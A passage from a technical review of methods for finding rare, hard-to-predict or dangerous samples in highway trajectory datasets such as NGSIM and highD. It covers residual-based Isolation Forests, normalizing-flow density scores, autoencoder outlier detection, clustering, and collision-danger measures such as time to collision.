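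Lyu and colleagues give the forest one number per scene. Sorting the scenes by that number would find the largest errors with less computation and without this risk. A forest is more useful when each item has many features. For example, in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) applied a neural variant to 100 hours of European test drives. They described each six-second window by its changes in speed, lane keeping, collision risk, weather and type of road. None of these features alone could sort the windows by how unusual they were.

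The user of an Isolation Forest also sets the expected share of outliers, called the contamination. Lyu and colleagues compared the rankings from runs at 10%, 15% and 20%. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, was at least 0.97 for all four scene scores. They took this as evidence of stability, but it is very weak evidence. Contamination only sets the threshold on the scores, according to the documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.IsolationForest*, a widely used implementation. With the same trees, the ranking would be identical at every setting, however poor the scores were. The small differences they found probably come from building new random trees for each run.

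A more informative test would change the predictor and compare the lists. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) reports results that suggest the lists would differ. Guo and Su fitted a mixture of two bell curves, one for routine errors and one for high errors, to the logarithm of the ADE on NGSIM. The high-error group made up 5.9% of the data with a graph-based predictor and 19.2% with an attention-based one.

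### The 2,832 flagged scenes

With the maximum as the scene score and a contamination of 15%, Lyu and colleagues flagged 2,832 scenes, which is only 9.8% of 28,982; 15% would be 4,347. A second Isolation Forest, run as a baseline with the same contamination, flagged 2,835. Both counts are 15% of about 18,900 scenes, so the comparison probably used only part of the data. The validation and test sets together have only about 8,700 scenes, so most of the scored scenes would then have come from the training set, where a network may have memorized some of the unusual cases it is supposed to find.

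The second forest used four physical features instead of a predictor: the shortest distance, the largest relative speed, the largest acceleration and the minimum time to collision (the time until two vehicles would collide at their current speeds). A simpler baseline flagged all 3,507 scenes with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds.

| Which baselines also flagged the scene | Scenes | Share |
|---|---|---|
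| Both | 1,713 | 60% |
| Only the forest on physical features | 512 | 18% |
| Only the time-to-collision threshold | 219 | 8% |
| Neither | 388 | 14% |

Lyu and colleagues emphasize the 388 scenes that both baselines missed. They illustrate these with a case in which a vehicle drifts sideways and the one behind brakes abruptly, while the time to collision stays above the threshold. It is a good example of what a pairwise measure can miss. But the count is weak evidence of the selection's quality, because a random selection of 2,832 scenes would have included more than 2,000 that neither baseline flagged. One swerve can also appear in several scenes, each centered on a different nearby car, so the 388 may represent far fewer events.

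A forest using four simple features and no neural network found 79% of the same scenes. For someone who wants a list of unusual moments on US-101, the predictor therefore adds fairly little to what speeds and distances already provide.

Human judgments would help settle whether the other scenes are worth having. *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) presents a city traffic test set of 160 sequences in which people marked the abnormal driving. The NGSIM scenes have no such labels.

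One recent check against labels, also in city traffic, had a modest result. In *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, Jaiswal (2026) ranked 1,322 five-second scenes by a network's prediction error, measured in the network's internal representation instead of in meters. The dataset's labels marked 43.6% of the scenes as complex, for example because of a turn across traffic. The ranking had an average precision of 0.512, compared with 0.489 for the same network without training and 0.436 for chance. In the top 5%, the part of the list that mining would keep, 65% of the untrained network's scenes were complex, compared with 56% of the trained network's, although that is only 66 scenes.

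Lyu and colleagues also sorted their flagged scenes into four clusters, using the maximum, mean and spread of the errors in sideways position and in speed. They interpret the clusters as unstable car following, sudden acceleration or braking, mild sideways drift, and abrupt sideways maneuvers. These labels describe the errors better than the driving. If the network forecasts a lane change but the driver stays in lane, the large sideways error may put the scene in the abrupt-maneuver cluster. The one example plotted for each cluster fits its label, but these examples cannot show how many of the other scenes fit theirs.

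### Does a surprising scene tend to be a dangerous one?

Lyu and colleagues computed Spearman's ρ between the anomaly scores and five measures of danger. Spearman's ρ is a correlation between two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. For distance and time to collision, the expected correlation is negative, because smaller values mean more danger.

| Measure | ρ with maximum | ρ with mean |
|---|---|---|
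| Harsh closing ratio | 0.312 | 0.088 |
| Variability of relative speed | 0.298 | 0.194 |
| Sideways excursion | 0.139 | 0.156 |
| Minimum distance along the road | −0.162 | −0.120 |
| Minimum time to collision | −0.235 | −0.085 |

All the correlations have the expected sign, and the maximum correlates more strongly than the mean with every measure except sideways excursion. But even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 10% of the variation in rank. The low correlation with sideways excursion fits the tendency of displacement errors to respond more to changes of speed than to lane changes. The extra speed term can only reinforce that tendency.

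A correlation over all scenes can understate agreement at the top of the ranking. Of the flagged scenes, 68% had a time to collision under 1.5 seconds, compared with 12% to 19% of all scenes, depending on which total is right. By a rough calculation, this overlap would produce a ρ of about −0.16 to −0.22 even if everything else were in random order. Most of the reported −0.235 could therefore come from the flagged scenes, and the order of the remaining scenes may have almost nothing to do with danger. Because mining keeps only the top of the list, the overlap is a better guide than the correlation to what mining would find.

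Some of that overlap may be an artifact. The residuals and the danger measures come from the same recorded positions and speeds, including the noise that Thiemann and colleagues found in the speeds. A tracking error that makes a car appear to move suddenly toward its neighbor both shortens the time to collision and raises the prediction error.

The study's physical figures also need checking. The largest relative speed averages 23.3 m/s (84 km/h) in flagged scenes and 18.5 m/s (67 km/h) in normal ones. Krajewski and colleagues found that no vehicle in this congested traffic averages more than 75 km/h, so differences this large between neighbors should be very rare, yet they are typical of the study's normal scenes. One possible cause is a mix-up of units. NGSIM stores positions in feet and speeds in feet per second, and studies such as *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026)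 convert them before computing anything else. If the two averages are really in feet per second, they equal 26 and 20 km/h, which is believable. This is a guess, and noise in the speeds could also inflate a maximum. If the study combined speeds in feet per second with distances in meters, every time to collision would be too short by a factor of 3.3, and the 1.5-second threshold would really have been about five seconds.

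Even with perfect data, the correlation should not be close to 1, because steady tailgating is dangerous but easy to predict, while a lane change without warning into a wide gap is hard to predict but endangers nobody. The danger measures are also uncertain. *Simulating the Unseen*, a 2025 paper on crash prediction, notes that many events with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely, and that researchers disagree on where danger begins.

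Residuals and time to collision can also diverge because a residual compares what happened with what the network predicted in that particular traffic, while time to collision has the same scale everywhere. *How corner is a corner case?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to generate test scenes from highD, addresses this difference. It measures the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another reaching it. It uses about a second of observed traffic to estimate how this gap is distributed over the ways the scene could naturally continue, then expresses any particular outcome as a percentile. A one-second gap may be extreme where vehicles normally keep well apart and ordinary where they pass closely. Correlating residuals with these percentiles would test more fairly whether surprise and danger go together, because both would be relative to the surrounding traffic.

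The correlations are too weak for a team to rely on prediction error to find near-collisions, so "safety-critical", the term Lyu and colleagues use for their target, overstates what the scores can identify. The weak correlations matter much less to a team that wants to know where its predictor fails, because a large residual is a failure of the predictor whether or not anyone was in danger.

### Brief spikes or longer episodes

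Because the maximum error worked well as a score, Lyu and colleagues infer that many safety-relevant events appear as short, high spikes in the error. Results in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) suggest that high error lasts longer. Guo and Su modeled the ADE over time as switching between a low-error and a high-error state. On NGSIM, the probability of a switch at each step was 0.15 in ordinary car following and 0.32 in stop-and-go traffic. If switches are equally likely in both directions, a high-error episode lasts on average about seven steps in car following and three in stop-and-go traffic.

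The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because some of the persistence in the ADE sequence comes from how ADE is computed. Each value averages the error over a whole forecast, and consecutive forecasts cover mostly the same future positions, so one sudden maneuver raises several values in a row.

Guo and Su instead use the sequence of errors to warn when a car's predictor becomes unreliable on the road. Their detector adds up evidence over blocks of 50 errors and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. On NGSIM, it had an AUROC of 0.93, meaning an abnormal case scored higher than a normal one 93% of the time. Two methods that score each moment separately reached 0.71 and 0.74.

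However, Guo and Su created the abnormal cases artificially, shifting the observed positions of vehicles by up to 1 m with a method from research on deliberately misleading predictors. The result therefore does not show that the detector finds unusual driving. Shifts averaging 0.46 m raised the ADE of a graph-based predictor from 0.73 m to 1.82 m, which shows how sensitive residuals are to the input. Position errors of similar size in a recording could move an ordinary scene far up the ranking, even if they were not chosen to mislead the predictor.

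## Finding rare and hard samples with density models

Rankings by prediction error depend on which predictor produced the errors, so Ding and Zhao score samples without running a predictor. Their method measures how common each recorded motion is, both over the three observed seconds and over all eight. If the first three seconds resemble many other samples but the full eight resemble hardly any, the driver probably did something hard to predict from those first three seconds.

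A density model can measure how rare a sample is. It learns how closely the samples are packed in each part of the space of possible motions, and it gives a low value to a sample with few others around it.

### A trajectory in 130 numbers

A density model needs the same set of features for every sample. Ding and Zhao cut each trajectory into five segments of equal length and compute 26 features for each segment.

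| Feature | Vehicles | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity, along and across the road | the target, the vehicles in front of it in its own lane and the two adjacent lanes, and the average of all others | 10 |
| Acceleration, along and across the road | the same | 10 |
| Gap along the road | from the target to each of the three vehicles in front | 3 |
| Relative speed along the road | the target compared with each of the three | 3 |

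Five segments give 130 numbers. If one of the three places in front is empty, its features get a fixed value. Vehicles behind the target are included only in the average of all others. This is surprising, since a driver who wants to change lanes has to watch the car behind in the next lane.

The history and the whole trajectory each get their own 130 numbers. History segments last 0.6 seconds, and segments of the whole trajectory last 1.6 seconds. Ding and Zhao also tried fewer segments and segments of a fixed duration, and compared how much RA-GAT's error rose on the hardest 5% of samples. The error rose by 82% with one segment, 99% with three and 108% with five. With segments of a fixed duration, it rose by only 39% to 70%.

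They explain the differences as a trade-off. Long segments smooth the motion too much (over a single eight-second segment, a drift to the left and back averages out to no sideways speed), while short ones pick up noise. Fixed durations probably did worse for a second reason too. With one-second segments, the history has 78 features and the whole trajectory has 208. Log densities tend to grow in size with the number of features, so the method would be subtracting scores on very different scales.

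### How a normalizing flow measures rarity

A normalizing flow is a density model that learns to convert complicated data into a simple, known distribution, usually a bell curve. The conversion has to be reversible, so no two inputs can end up at the same point.

Suppose that speed is the only feature, and that speeds in a recording follow a bell curve with an average of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 4 m/s (invented figures). Subtracting 10 and dividing by 4 converts them to the standard bell curve. A speed of 10 m/s becomes 0, where the curve peaks at a height of 0.399, and a speed of 22 m/s becomes 3, where the height is 0.0044. The conversion also squeezes every 4 m/s into one unit, so the densities of the original speeds are a quarter of these heights, about 0.10 and 0.0011. The natural logarithms of these densities are −2.3 and −6.8, and the lower value belongs to the rarer speed.

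The general rule is the change-of-variables formula. For a list of features $v$ and a conversion $h$,

$$\log p(v)=\log p_b\big(h(v)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial h(v)}{\partial v}\right|$$

where $p_b$ is the density of the simple distribution. The determinant measures how much $h$ stretches or squeezes the space around $v$, and it replaces the division by four.

For 130 features and an arbitrary neural network, this determinant would be slow to compute. Ding and Zhao avoid the problem with a design that Dinh, Krueger and Bengio introduced in *NICE* (2014). Each layer divides the features into two groups. It leaves the first group alone and shifts the second by an amount that a neural network $m$ computes from the first:

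$$y_1=v_1,\qquad y_2=v_2+m(v_1)$$

For example, the first group might contain the speed and the second the gap to the car in front. If drivers at 20 m/s usually keep a gap of 30 m, $m$ can learn to return −30 at that speed. A 12 m gap then becomes −18, which stands out even though 12 m is common in slower traffic. Subtracting the same amount reverses the step. Because a shift doesn't stretch anything, the determinant of each layer is exactly 1. Dinh and colleagues stack several such layers, alternating which group is shifted, and end with one that multiplies each number by a learned factor.

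Those factors are the same for every sample, so in NICE the determinant adds the same constant to every log density and does not change their order. If the simple distribution is a bell curve, a sample's rank depends only on how far from the center the flow places it.

### An ordinary start with an odd ending

Ding and Zhao train one flow on the histories and another on the whole trajectories. They define three scores for sample $i$, with $x_i$ for the history, $z_i$ for the whole trajectory and $y_i$ for the future:

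$$C_{x_i}=\log p_X(x_i),\qquad C_{z_i}=\log p_Z(z_i),\qquad C_{y_i|x_i}=C_{z_i}-\lambda\,C_{x_i}$$

The first score measures the rarity of the history, the second measures the rarity of the whole trajectory, and the third is their measure of hardness. A lower value of any score means a more extreme sample, and mining keeps the lowest few percent. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much of the history score to subtract, and they settled on 0.5.

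Two invented samples show its effect. One driver starts normally and then does something odd, while the other drives oddly from start to finish.

| | $C_x$ | $C_z$ | Hardness, λ = 0 | Hardness, λ = 0.5 | Hardness, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start, odd ending | −20 | −60 | −60 | −50 | −40 |
| Odd throughout | −80 | −80 | −80 | −40 | 0 |

With λ = 0, the score is the rarity of the whole trajectory, and the consistently odd driver ranks first. At 0.5 the order reverses, because the odd driver's history already showed that something unusual was going on, whereas the other driver's history gave no sign of what followed.

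### Why half of the history score works better than all of it

Probability theory seems to fix λ at 1. The probability of a whole trajectory is the probability of its history times the probability of the future given that history, so

$$\log P(Y|X)=\log P(Z)-\log P(X)$$

The right-hand side is the hardness score, with no parameters left to choose. But when Ding and Zhao varied λ from 0 to 1, the error on the mined samples dropped markedly once λ passed 0.5. They call the score a heuristic and do not explain the drop, which has at least three plausible causes.

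First, the two flows describe different quantities. The formula requires the history to be part of the whole trajectory, in the same coordinates. But the whole trajectory's second segment runs from 1.6 to 3.2 seconds, across the moment of prediction, and one cannot recover the five history segments from it.

This matters because a density depends on how the data are written down. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that a reversible change of features can arbitrarily rearrange a ranking by density, even if the density model is perfect. For example, suppose a gap of 5 m has a density of 0.010 per meter and a gap of 80 m has a density of 0.002, so the long gap counts as rarer. If an engineer replaces the gap with its logarithm, the change of variables multiplies each density by the gap itself. The densities become 0.05 and 0.16, so the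 short gap now counts as rarer, although the data contain the same information. Subtracting two densities in different coordinates therefore gives a number that may be useful but is not the probability of the future.

Another cause is that real predictors are imperfect. $P(Y|X)$ measures how surprising the future would be to someone who knew exactly how drivers behave after every kind of history. A trained network has seen few examples of what follows a rare history, so its forecast may be poor even if the driver does what most would do. Ding and Zhao's results support this, since RA-GAT's errors on the 5% of samples with the rarest histories were 45% above its average. With λ = 1, the score fully discounts the rarity of these histories and so ranks the samples as easier.

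*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022), by Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo, gave Ding and Zhao the idea of using flows. It makes a related distinction between "rare" objects, for which the detector has had too little training data, and "hard" objects, which are inherently ambiguous, for instance because another object hides most of them. More data helps only with rare objects. Jiang and colleagues labeled a further 3% of their data, chosen mainly for rarity, which raised their detector's average precision on large vehicles by 31%. Large errors in trajectory prediction can come from either rarity or ambiguity, which is a good reason not to subtract rarity completely.

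The last cause is noise in each flow's density estimates, which are least accurate for unusual samples. Subtracting the full history score adds all of that score's error to the result, and a smaller λ adds less of it.

A flow that learns the density of the future directly, with the history as an input, would remove the mismatch in coordinates. *TrajFlow* (2025) describes a predictor of this kind, tested on drone recordings of German intersections. If its densities also ranked hard samples less well than λ = 0.5 does, the mismatch could not be the main problem. However, the score would again come from a predictor.

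### Twice the average error, on 100 samples

The main test uses the same 2,000 NGSIM samples as the Kalman ranking. Ding and Zhao drew them at random from recordings of more than 11,000 vehicles, so near-duplicates from overlapping windows should matter little. They scored each sample and measured how much larger the errors of three predictors were on the most extreme ones. Two of the predictors, CS-LSTM and V-LSTM, are from Deo and Trivedi. V-LSTM uses only the target vehicle's own track, while CS-LSTM and the third predictor, RA-GAT, take the neighbors into account.

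The table shows the change in RMSE at five seconds for the top 5%, compared with all 2,000 samples.

| Top 5% by | RA-GAT | CS-LSTM | V-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the history | +44.6% | +45.5% | +25.6% |
| Rarity of the whole trajectory | +105.3% | +99.9% | +77.9% |
| Hardness, λ = 0.5 | +108.1% | +106.7% | +102.5% |

The hardness score roughly doubles the error of all three, although none of them had any part in computing it. For RA-GAT, the RMSE goes from 4.50 m to 9.36 m. If that figure pools the squared errors of all samples, the mined 5% supplies

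$$0.05\times\left(\frac{9.36}{4.50}\right)^2\approx 22\%$$

of the total squared error. The top 20% by the same score supplies about 44%.

Most of this comes from the rarity of the whole trajectory. Subtracting half of the history score adds less than three percentage points for RA-GAT and about seven for CS-LSTM. Only V-LSTM gains a lot, almost 25 points.

The hardness score's real advantage over the constant-velocity Kalman filter may well be smaller than the results suggest, or zero. RA-GAT's error rose by 98.7% on the filter's top 5% of samples and by 108.1% on the hardness score's. But each subset contains only 100 samples, and their total squared errors differ by about 770 m², which three samples with errors of 16 m could account for. The hardness score also led by 0.5 to 7 points at mining ratios of 10%, 15% and 20%, but these larger subsets contain the smaller ones, so they are not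 independent tests. Ding and Zhao also chose λ and the segments by looking at prediction errors on the same 2,000 samples, while the filter has nothing comparable to tune.

They also report coverage, the share of a predictor's worst samples that the mined subset contains. At a mining ratio of 5%, a random subset would cover about 5% of them.

| Top 5% by hardness, compared with the worst 5% of | Coverage |
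|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 41% |
| V-LSTM | 39% |
| RA-GAT | 29% |
| CS-LSTM | 28% |

This is far better than chance, but the method still misses 61 to 72 of every 100 samples on which a network does worst. Even with a longer list, at a ratio of 20%, the coverage for RA-GAT is still only 40.5%, compared with 20% by chance.

Ding and Zhao take the similar figures for the three networks as a sign that the list is not tied to any one of them. This is reasonable, but coverage in the table is highest for the two predictors that look only at the target's own track and lowest for the two that use the neighbors. The hardness score may be less good at finding the worst samples of predictors that make good use of the neighbors. It would help to know how much the networks' own worst samples overlap, because if they differ, no single list can cover all of them well.

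### Which maneuvers the score picks out

In some ways, the examples that Ding and Zhao plotted support the method better than the error figures do. In the cancelled lane change, the whole trajectory is extremely rare. A ranking by final displacement error could miss this sample, but the flow uses sideways speeds in every segment and doesn't depend on where the car finishes. Another mined sample has an ordinary history followed by an uncommon sideways movement.

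A density model doesn't give extra weight to errors along the road. It compares each feature with its usual spread, and sideways speeds on a freeway vary very little, so a modest drift can count for as much as hard braking. Braking and acceleration still dominate RMSE, so a test that uses only RMSE may undervalue the samples that distinguish this list from the Kalman filter's. At 5%, the two lists differ in 59 of their 100 samples, and a developer with time to look at 159 samples could use both.

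Three of the plotted samples show cars accelerating out of dense traffic. Their whole trajectories were not rare enough to score among the lowest on $C_z$. But crawling in a queue is one of the most common histories in NGSIM, so $C_x$ was high, and subtracting half of it put these samples in the mined set. They show the benefit of the history score most clearly. A car that braked hard behind another was close to the threshold, so a slightly stricter ratio might have excluded it. The scores cannot show whether every such case is real driving or a tracking error.

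### How far can the densities be trusted?

Flows have a poor reputation for finding anomalies in images. A flow trained on photographs of animals and vehicles can give a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like its training data. Finding anomalies in tables of features is much easier for flows. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested the flow NICE against 13 other methods on 47 tabular datasets. NICE had the highest mean AUROC, 0.86, compared with 0.80 for an Isolation Forest, and more elaborate flows mostly did no better. On that evidence, Ding and Zhao's simple flow was a sensible choice.

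Ding and Zhao's setting is less favorable than the benchmark in two ways, though. Kim and colleagues trained each flow only on normal data and tested it on samples it had not seen, but Ding and Zhao fitted both flows to the same 2,000 samples they then ranked, including the unusual ones. A flexible model with 130 inputs can memorize some of those samples, as a predictor can, and give them a high density. Cross-fitting would avoid this, and NGSIM contains far more than 2,000 samples.

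The other difference is correlation between features, which was strong in most of the datasets on which NICE failed to finish in the top two. Ding and Zhao's features are related by construction. The relative speed to the car in front is the difference between two speeds already on the list, so 15 of the 130 numbers add nothing as long as the vehicles are there. Dinh and colleagues note that a flow can treat such a redundant direction as having no width, by letting its scaling factor grow toward infinity. Tiny departures from the relation would then look extremely rare. A missing vehicle is recorded with fixed values that break the relation, so some samples may score as rare mainly because a neighbor is absent. Leaving out the relative speeds would be an easy way to check this.

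Mining also relies on the extremes of the density, which are the hardest part to estimate. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, studied 2,916 cut-ins from highD, each described by four numbers: the speeds of both vehicles, the sideways speed of the vehicle cutting in and the distance between them. They compared a flow with kernel density estimation, an older method that places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. The flow fitted unseen cut-ins better overall. At the extremes, it did worse than kernel density estimation when trained on about 1,200 cut-ins or fewer, and no better when trained on more.

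When de Gelder and colleagues used the two densities to estimate how often a simulated driver would crash, the estimates differed by a factor of about 40. A ranking depends only on the order of the samples, so it can be right even when the densities are too inaccurate for estimating risk. But this disagreement arose with only four numbers per sample. Ding and Zhao had 130 numbers per sample and fewer samples, which makes a density harder to estimate.

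### Moving cars, newer predictors and highD

The hardness score needs all eight seconds, so it is useful for sorting recordings but not for warning a moving car that its next forecast may fail. Only the rarity of the history is available then. The 5% of samples with the rarest histories contained only 11% to 12% of each network's worst samples, so a warning based on that 5% alone would miss almost nine in ten of them.

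The predictors tested date from 2018 and 2021. Ding and Zhao left newer predictors and other recordings to future work, and no published follow-up seems to have tested either. If coverage falls as predictors make better use of the surrounding traffic, it should be lower for current ones.

On highD the list would probably look quite different. *Conditional Flow Variational Autoencoders for Structured Sequence Prediction* (2019), which tested a flow-based predictor on that dataset, describes driving straight on as the one main pattern among the recorded futures. An ordinary lane change that begins after the moment of prediction would therefore have a high hardness score, because it combines a common history with an uncommon full trajectory. As with a lateral ranking by the Kalman filter, a mining ratio of 5% might return mostly such lane changes. Acceleration out of a queue could drop out of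 the list, because crawling traffic is unusual in highD and the history score would no longer be high.

*Flow to Rare Events* (2024) also fits a flow to highD, but uses it to generate rare situations for testing automated vehicles rather than to find them among the recorded samples.

### Outliers that developers judged for themselves

Besides measuring prediction error, researchers can check a list of unusual samples by showing them to people. Sonntag, Vater and colleagues did this in *Detecting Edge Cases from Trajectory Datasets Using Deep Learning Based Outlier Detection* (2024) for the exiD recordings of Autobahn entrances and exits. They cut 50,000 vehicle tracks into about 100,000 segments of up to ten seconds, each with one main activity such as following a car or changing lanes.

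Their method replaces hand-made features with two autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to compress an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the input from that list. The list therefore has to keep the information most needed to rebuild the input. The first autoencoder compresses each moment, including the lane markings and all vehicles within 50 m on the same road, into 64 numbers. The second compresses the sequence of moments into a single point for the whole segment. The segment's outlier score is the distance from that point to its tenth-nearest neighbor.

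This distance also measures density, because a point whose tenth neighbor is far away lies in a sparse region. Like a flow's density, it depends on the coordinates. Here the coordinates depend partly on labels, because training pulled segments with the same activity closer together.

Only about 15 segments, or 0.015% of the total, scored above 0.35, where the distribution thinned out. This selection is far stricter than Ding and Zhao's 5%. Two of the high scores came from errors in the dataset. The real events included a truck that drove slowly from the exit lane back onto the Autobahn and a car that crossed from the left lane over several lanes and a solid line to stop on the shoulder.

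Sonntag and colleagues then showed 21 developers of automated driving short overhead videos of the top 15 segments, excluding dataset errors, and 10 random ones. The developers rated most of the random clips as rather normal, but spread their ratings of the outliers about evenly from "normal" to "very unusual". The selection was clearly better than chance, but the developers still considered many of even the most extreme 15 in 100,000 segments ordinary driving.

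About 80% of the developers also said that the 25 clips included at least one edge case, meaning a rare situation that an automated car needs special design work to handle. A single clip was enough for a developer to say yes, and about half of them named the same one, the car that stopped on the shoulder. The survey could not show how many unusual segments the method had missed, and nobody measured whether a predictor did badly on the segments it found.

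Carmakers use similar tools. Porsche's *Identifying corner cases* describes searching videos and sensor data from test drives with a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that represents each input as a range of possible codes.

### Can clusters reveal rare behavior?

*LongComp* (2025), a study of how predictors handle unfamiliar combinations of conditions, notes that much of the earlier work on finding scenarios relied on hand-written rules or clustering. Clustering groups similar scenes together, so rare behavior could show up as a very small group or as a scene that fits badly into its group. Lyu and colleagues instead used prediction error to flag scenes first, then clustered only those.

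In *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data*, Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder to sort 16,768 lane-change scenes from highD into 64 groups. They wanted categories for testing automated vehicles, but one of their checks also matters for finding rare cases. They added a distant vehicle to existing scenes that kept its speed and lane and did not influence the driver changing lanes. A sensible grouping should keep such a scene in the same group, but only 6.8% of the altered scenes stayed in theirs.

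Roßberg and colleagues then also trained the network to predict, from its compressed description, the type of maneuver and how strongly each neighbor influenced the driver. The share rose to 56.8%, a large improvement, but an irrelevant car still changed the group of more than four scenes in ten. A similar model may therefore also count a scene as an outlier because of an irrelevant car. Such cars can also affect Ding and Zhao's features, which include the average motion of all other vehicles.

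The study also reports that the groups became purer. Uncertainty about the maneuver type within a group, measured as entropy, fell from 3.01 to 1.24 bits, out of a maximum of 3.32. This result is harder to interpret because the measure relies on the network's own maneuver classifier, and the weight for training that classifier was zero in the run without added knowledge. An untrained classifier gives nearly equal probabilities to all maneuver types, so its entropy would be close to the maximum however pure the groups were.

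Roßberg and colleagues found that simple rules detected when drivers changed their behavior more accurately than a clustering network did. The rules were thresholds on acceleration and sideways movement. In 100 tracks the researchers had labeled by hand, the rules found 92% of the changes, and 74% of their detections were correct. The network found 72% of the changes, and only 30% of its detections were correct. The researchers conclude that highD has too little variety for clustering to work well without expert knowledge. This also supports using hand-made features like Ding and Zhao's when data are limited.

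But rules can remove rare cases before the search begins. A sideways drift counts as a lane change only if it exceeds a set distance; otherwise it counts as keeping the lane. A driver who starts to change lanes but soon decides against it stays below that distance, so the scene never reaches the clustering step.

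## Ranking by measures of collision danger

A sample can be rare or hard without any two vehicles coming close, so a search for dangerous samples needs a different kind of score. Since the 1970s, traffic engineers have used surrogate safety measures, which are proxies for crash risk computed from positions and speeds. They use these proxies because crashes at any one site are too infrequent to reveal a problem quickly.

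### Three measures for one car behind another

Three of these measures recur in work on freeway recordings. For a follower with speed $v_F$, a leader with speed $v_L$ in the same lane and a gap $d$ between their bumpers, they are time to collision (TTC), time headway (THW) and the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC):

$$\mathrm{TTC}=\frac{d}{v_F-v_L},\qquad \mathrm{THW}=\frac{d}{v_F},\qquad \mathrm{DRAC}=\frac{(v_F-v_L)^2}{2d}$$

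Time to collision (TTC) is the time until the vehicles touch if both keep their speed. Time headway (THW) is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the smallest constant deceleration that would bring the follower down to the leader's speed before they touch. If the follower is not faster than the leader, TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero.

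If a follower at 30 m/s is 20 m behind a leader at 25 m/s, the TTC is 20/5 = 4 s, the THW is 20/30 = 0.67 s and the DRAC is 25/40 = 0.625 m/s². Very gentle braking is enough to avoid a collision if the leader keeps its speed, but the follower would have little time to react if the leader braked hard.

Definitions vary between studies. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) omits the 2 from the DRAC formula, which doubles every value and gives 1.25 m/s² for the same two cars. The doubling does not change a ranking by DRAC alone, but it changes which cars exceed a threshold and how much DRAC contributes to a combined score.

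The three formulas also ignore braking by the leader. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021), a review of such measures, gives a more general version that includes it. If the leader in the example starts to brake at 3 m/s², the follower has to brake at 3.625 m/s² instead of 0.625 m/s². The TTC is still 4 s at that moment because the speeds have not changed.

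TTC and DRAC can rank the same cars differently. Combining their formulas gives

$$\mathrm{DRAC}=\frac{v_F-v_L}{2\,\mathrm{TTC}}$$

so for a given TTC, a larger speed difference demands harder braking. In stop-and-go traffic, a car closing a 3 m gap at 2 m/s has a TTC of 1.5 s and a DRAC of 0.67 m/s². A car at 30 m/s that is 50 m from the end of a queue moving at 10 m/s has a longer TTC, 2.5 s, but a DRAC of 4 m/s². A ranking by TTC puts the car in stop-and-go traffic first, although its driver barely has to touch the brake.

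### Danger without surprise, and surprise without danger

A dangerous case can be easy to predict, as with steady tailgating, and a case that is hard to predict can involve little danger of collision, as with braking on an empty road. The last column gives the error at the end of a five-second forecast that assumes constant velocity.

| | TTC | THW | DRAC | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating 10 m behind a car, both at 120 km/h | infinite | 0.3 s | 0 | 0 m |
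| Braking at 3 m/s² with nobody nearby | infinite | infinite | 0 | 37.5 m |

Only THW flags the tailgater. Real drivers never match speeds exactly, but a tailgater closing a 10 m gap at 0.2 m/s still has a TTC of 50 s, which is too long to indicate danger. *Highway traffic data*, a study of highD by Kruber, Wurst and colleagues (2019), therefore uses TTC for vehicles that are closing in and THW for tailgating, which it describes as a latent risk. None of the three measures flags the car braking alone, which is correct.

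None of the three formulas covers a car that drifts sideways toward a neighbor, because neither vehicle is following the other. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of 56 sources, states that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict. Crossing paths can be handled with a two-dimensional TTC or with post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it. Post-encroachment time is known only after the event, but it can still be used to search recordings.

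Lane changes can also produce false alarms. Kruber and colleagues manually checked the 36 tracks in highD with a minimum TTC of 0.8 s or less. Five had faulty vehicle detections, and almost all the others involved lane changes. The highD software treats a car as following its old leader until the car's whole outline has crossed the lane marking. A driver who pulls out late to overtake a truck can therefore have a very low TTC even when the two vehicles' paths no longer overlap. Selecting only the lowest TTCs in highD will mostly yield such maneuvers.

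### Turning several measures into one score

Each measure misses something, so researchers combine them. They first reduce each measure to a single value for the whole sample, usually its value at the worst moment. Westhofen and colleagues also describe measures that take duration into account. Suppose one driver has a TTC of 1.0 s for 0.2 s, and another has a TTC of 1.4 s for 3 s. Minimum TTC ranks the first driver higher, while time spent below 1.5 s ranks the second higher. Westhofen and colleagues say there is not yet a basis for calling any one choice best.

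The next step is to make larger numbers mean more danger, which for TTC and THW means taking the inverse. Kruber and colleagues tested a simple combination from earlier research on how drivers perceive risk:

$$\mathrm{RP}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{THW}}+\frac{4}{\mathrm{TTC}}$$

In the earlier study, every driver braked once this value reached 2.0. The two cars in the first example score 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The tailgater scores 3.3, but that study considered only drivers who were closing in, so its weights were not fitted to steady tailgating.

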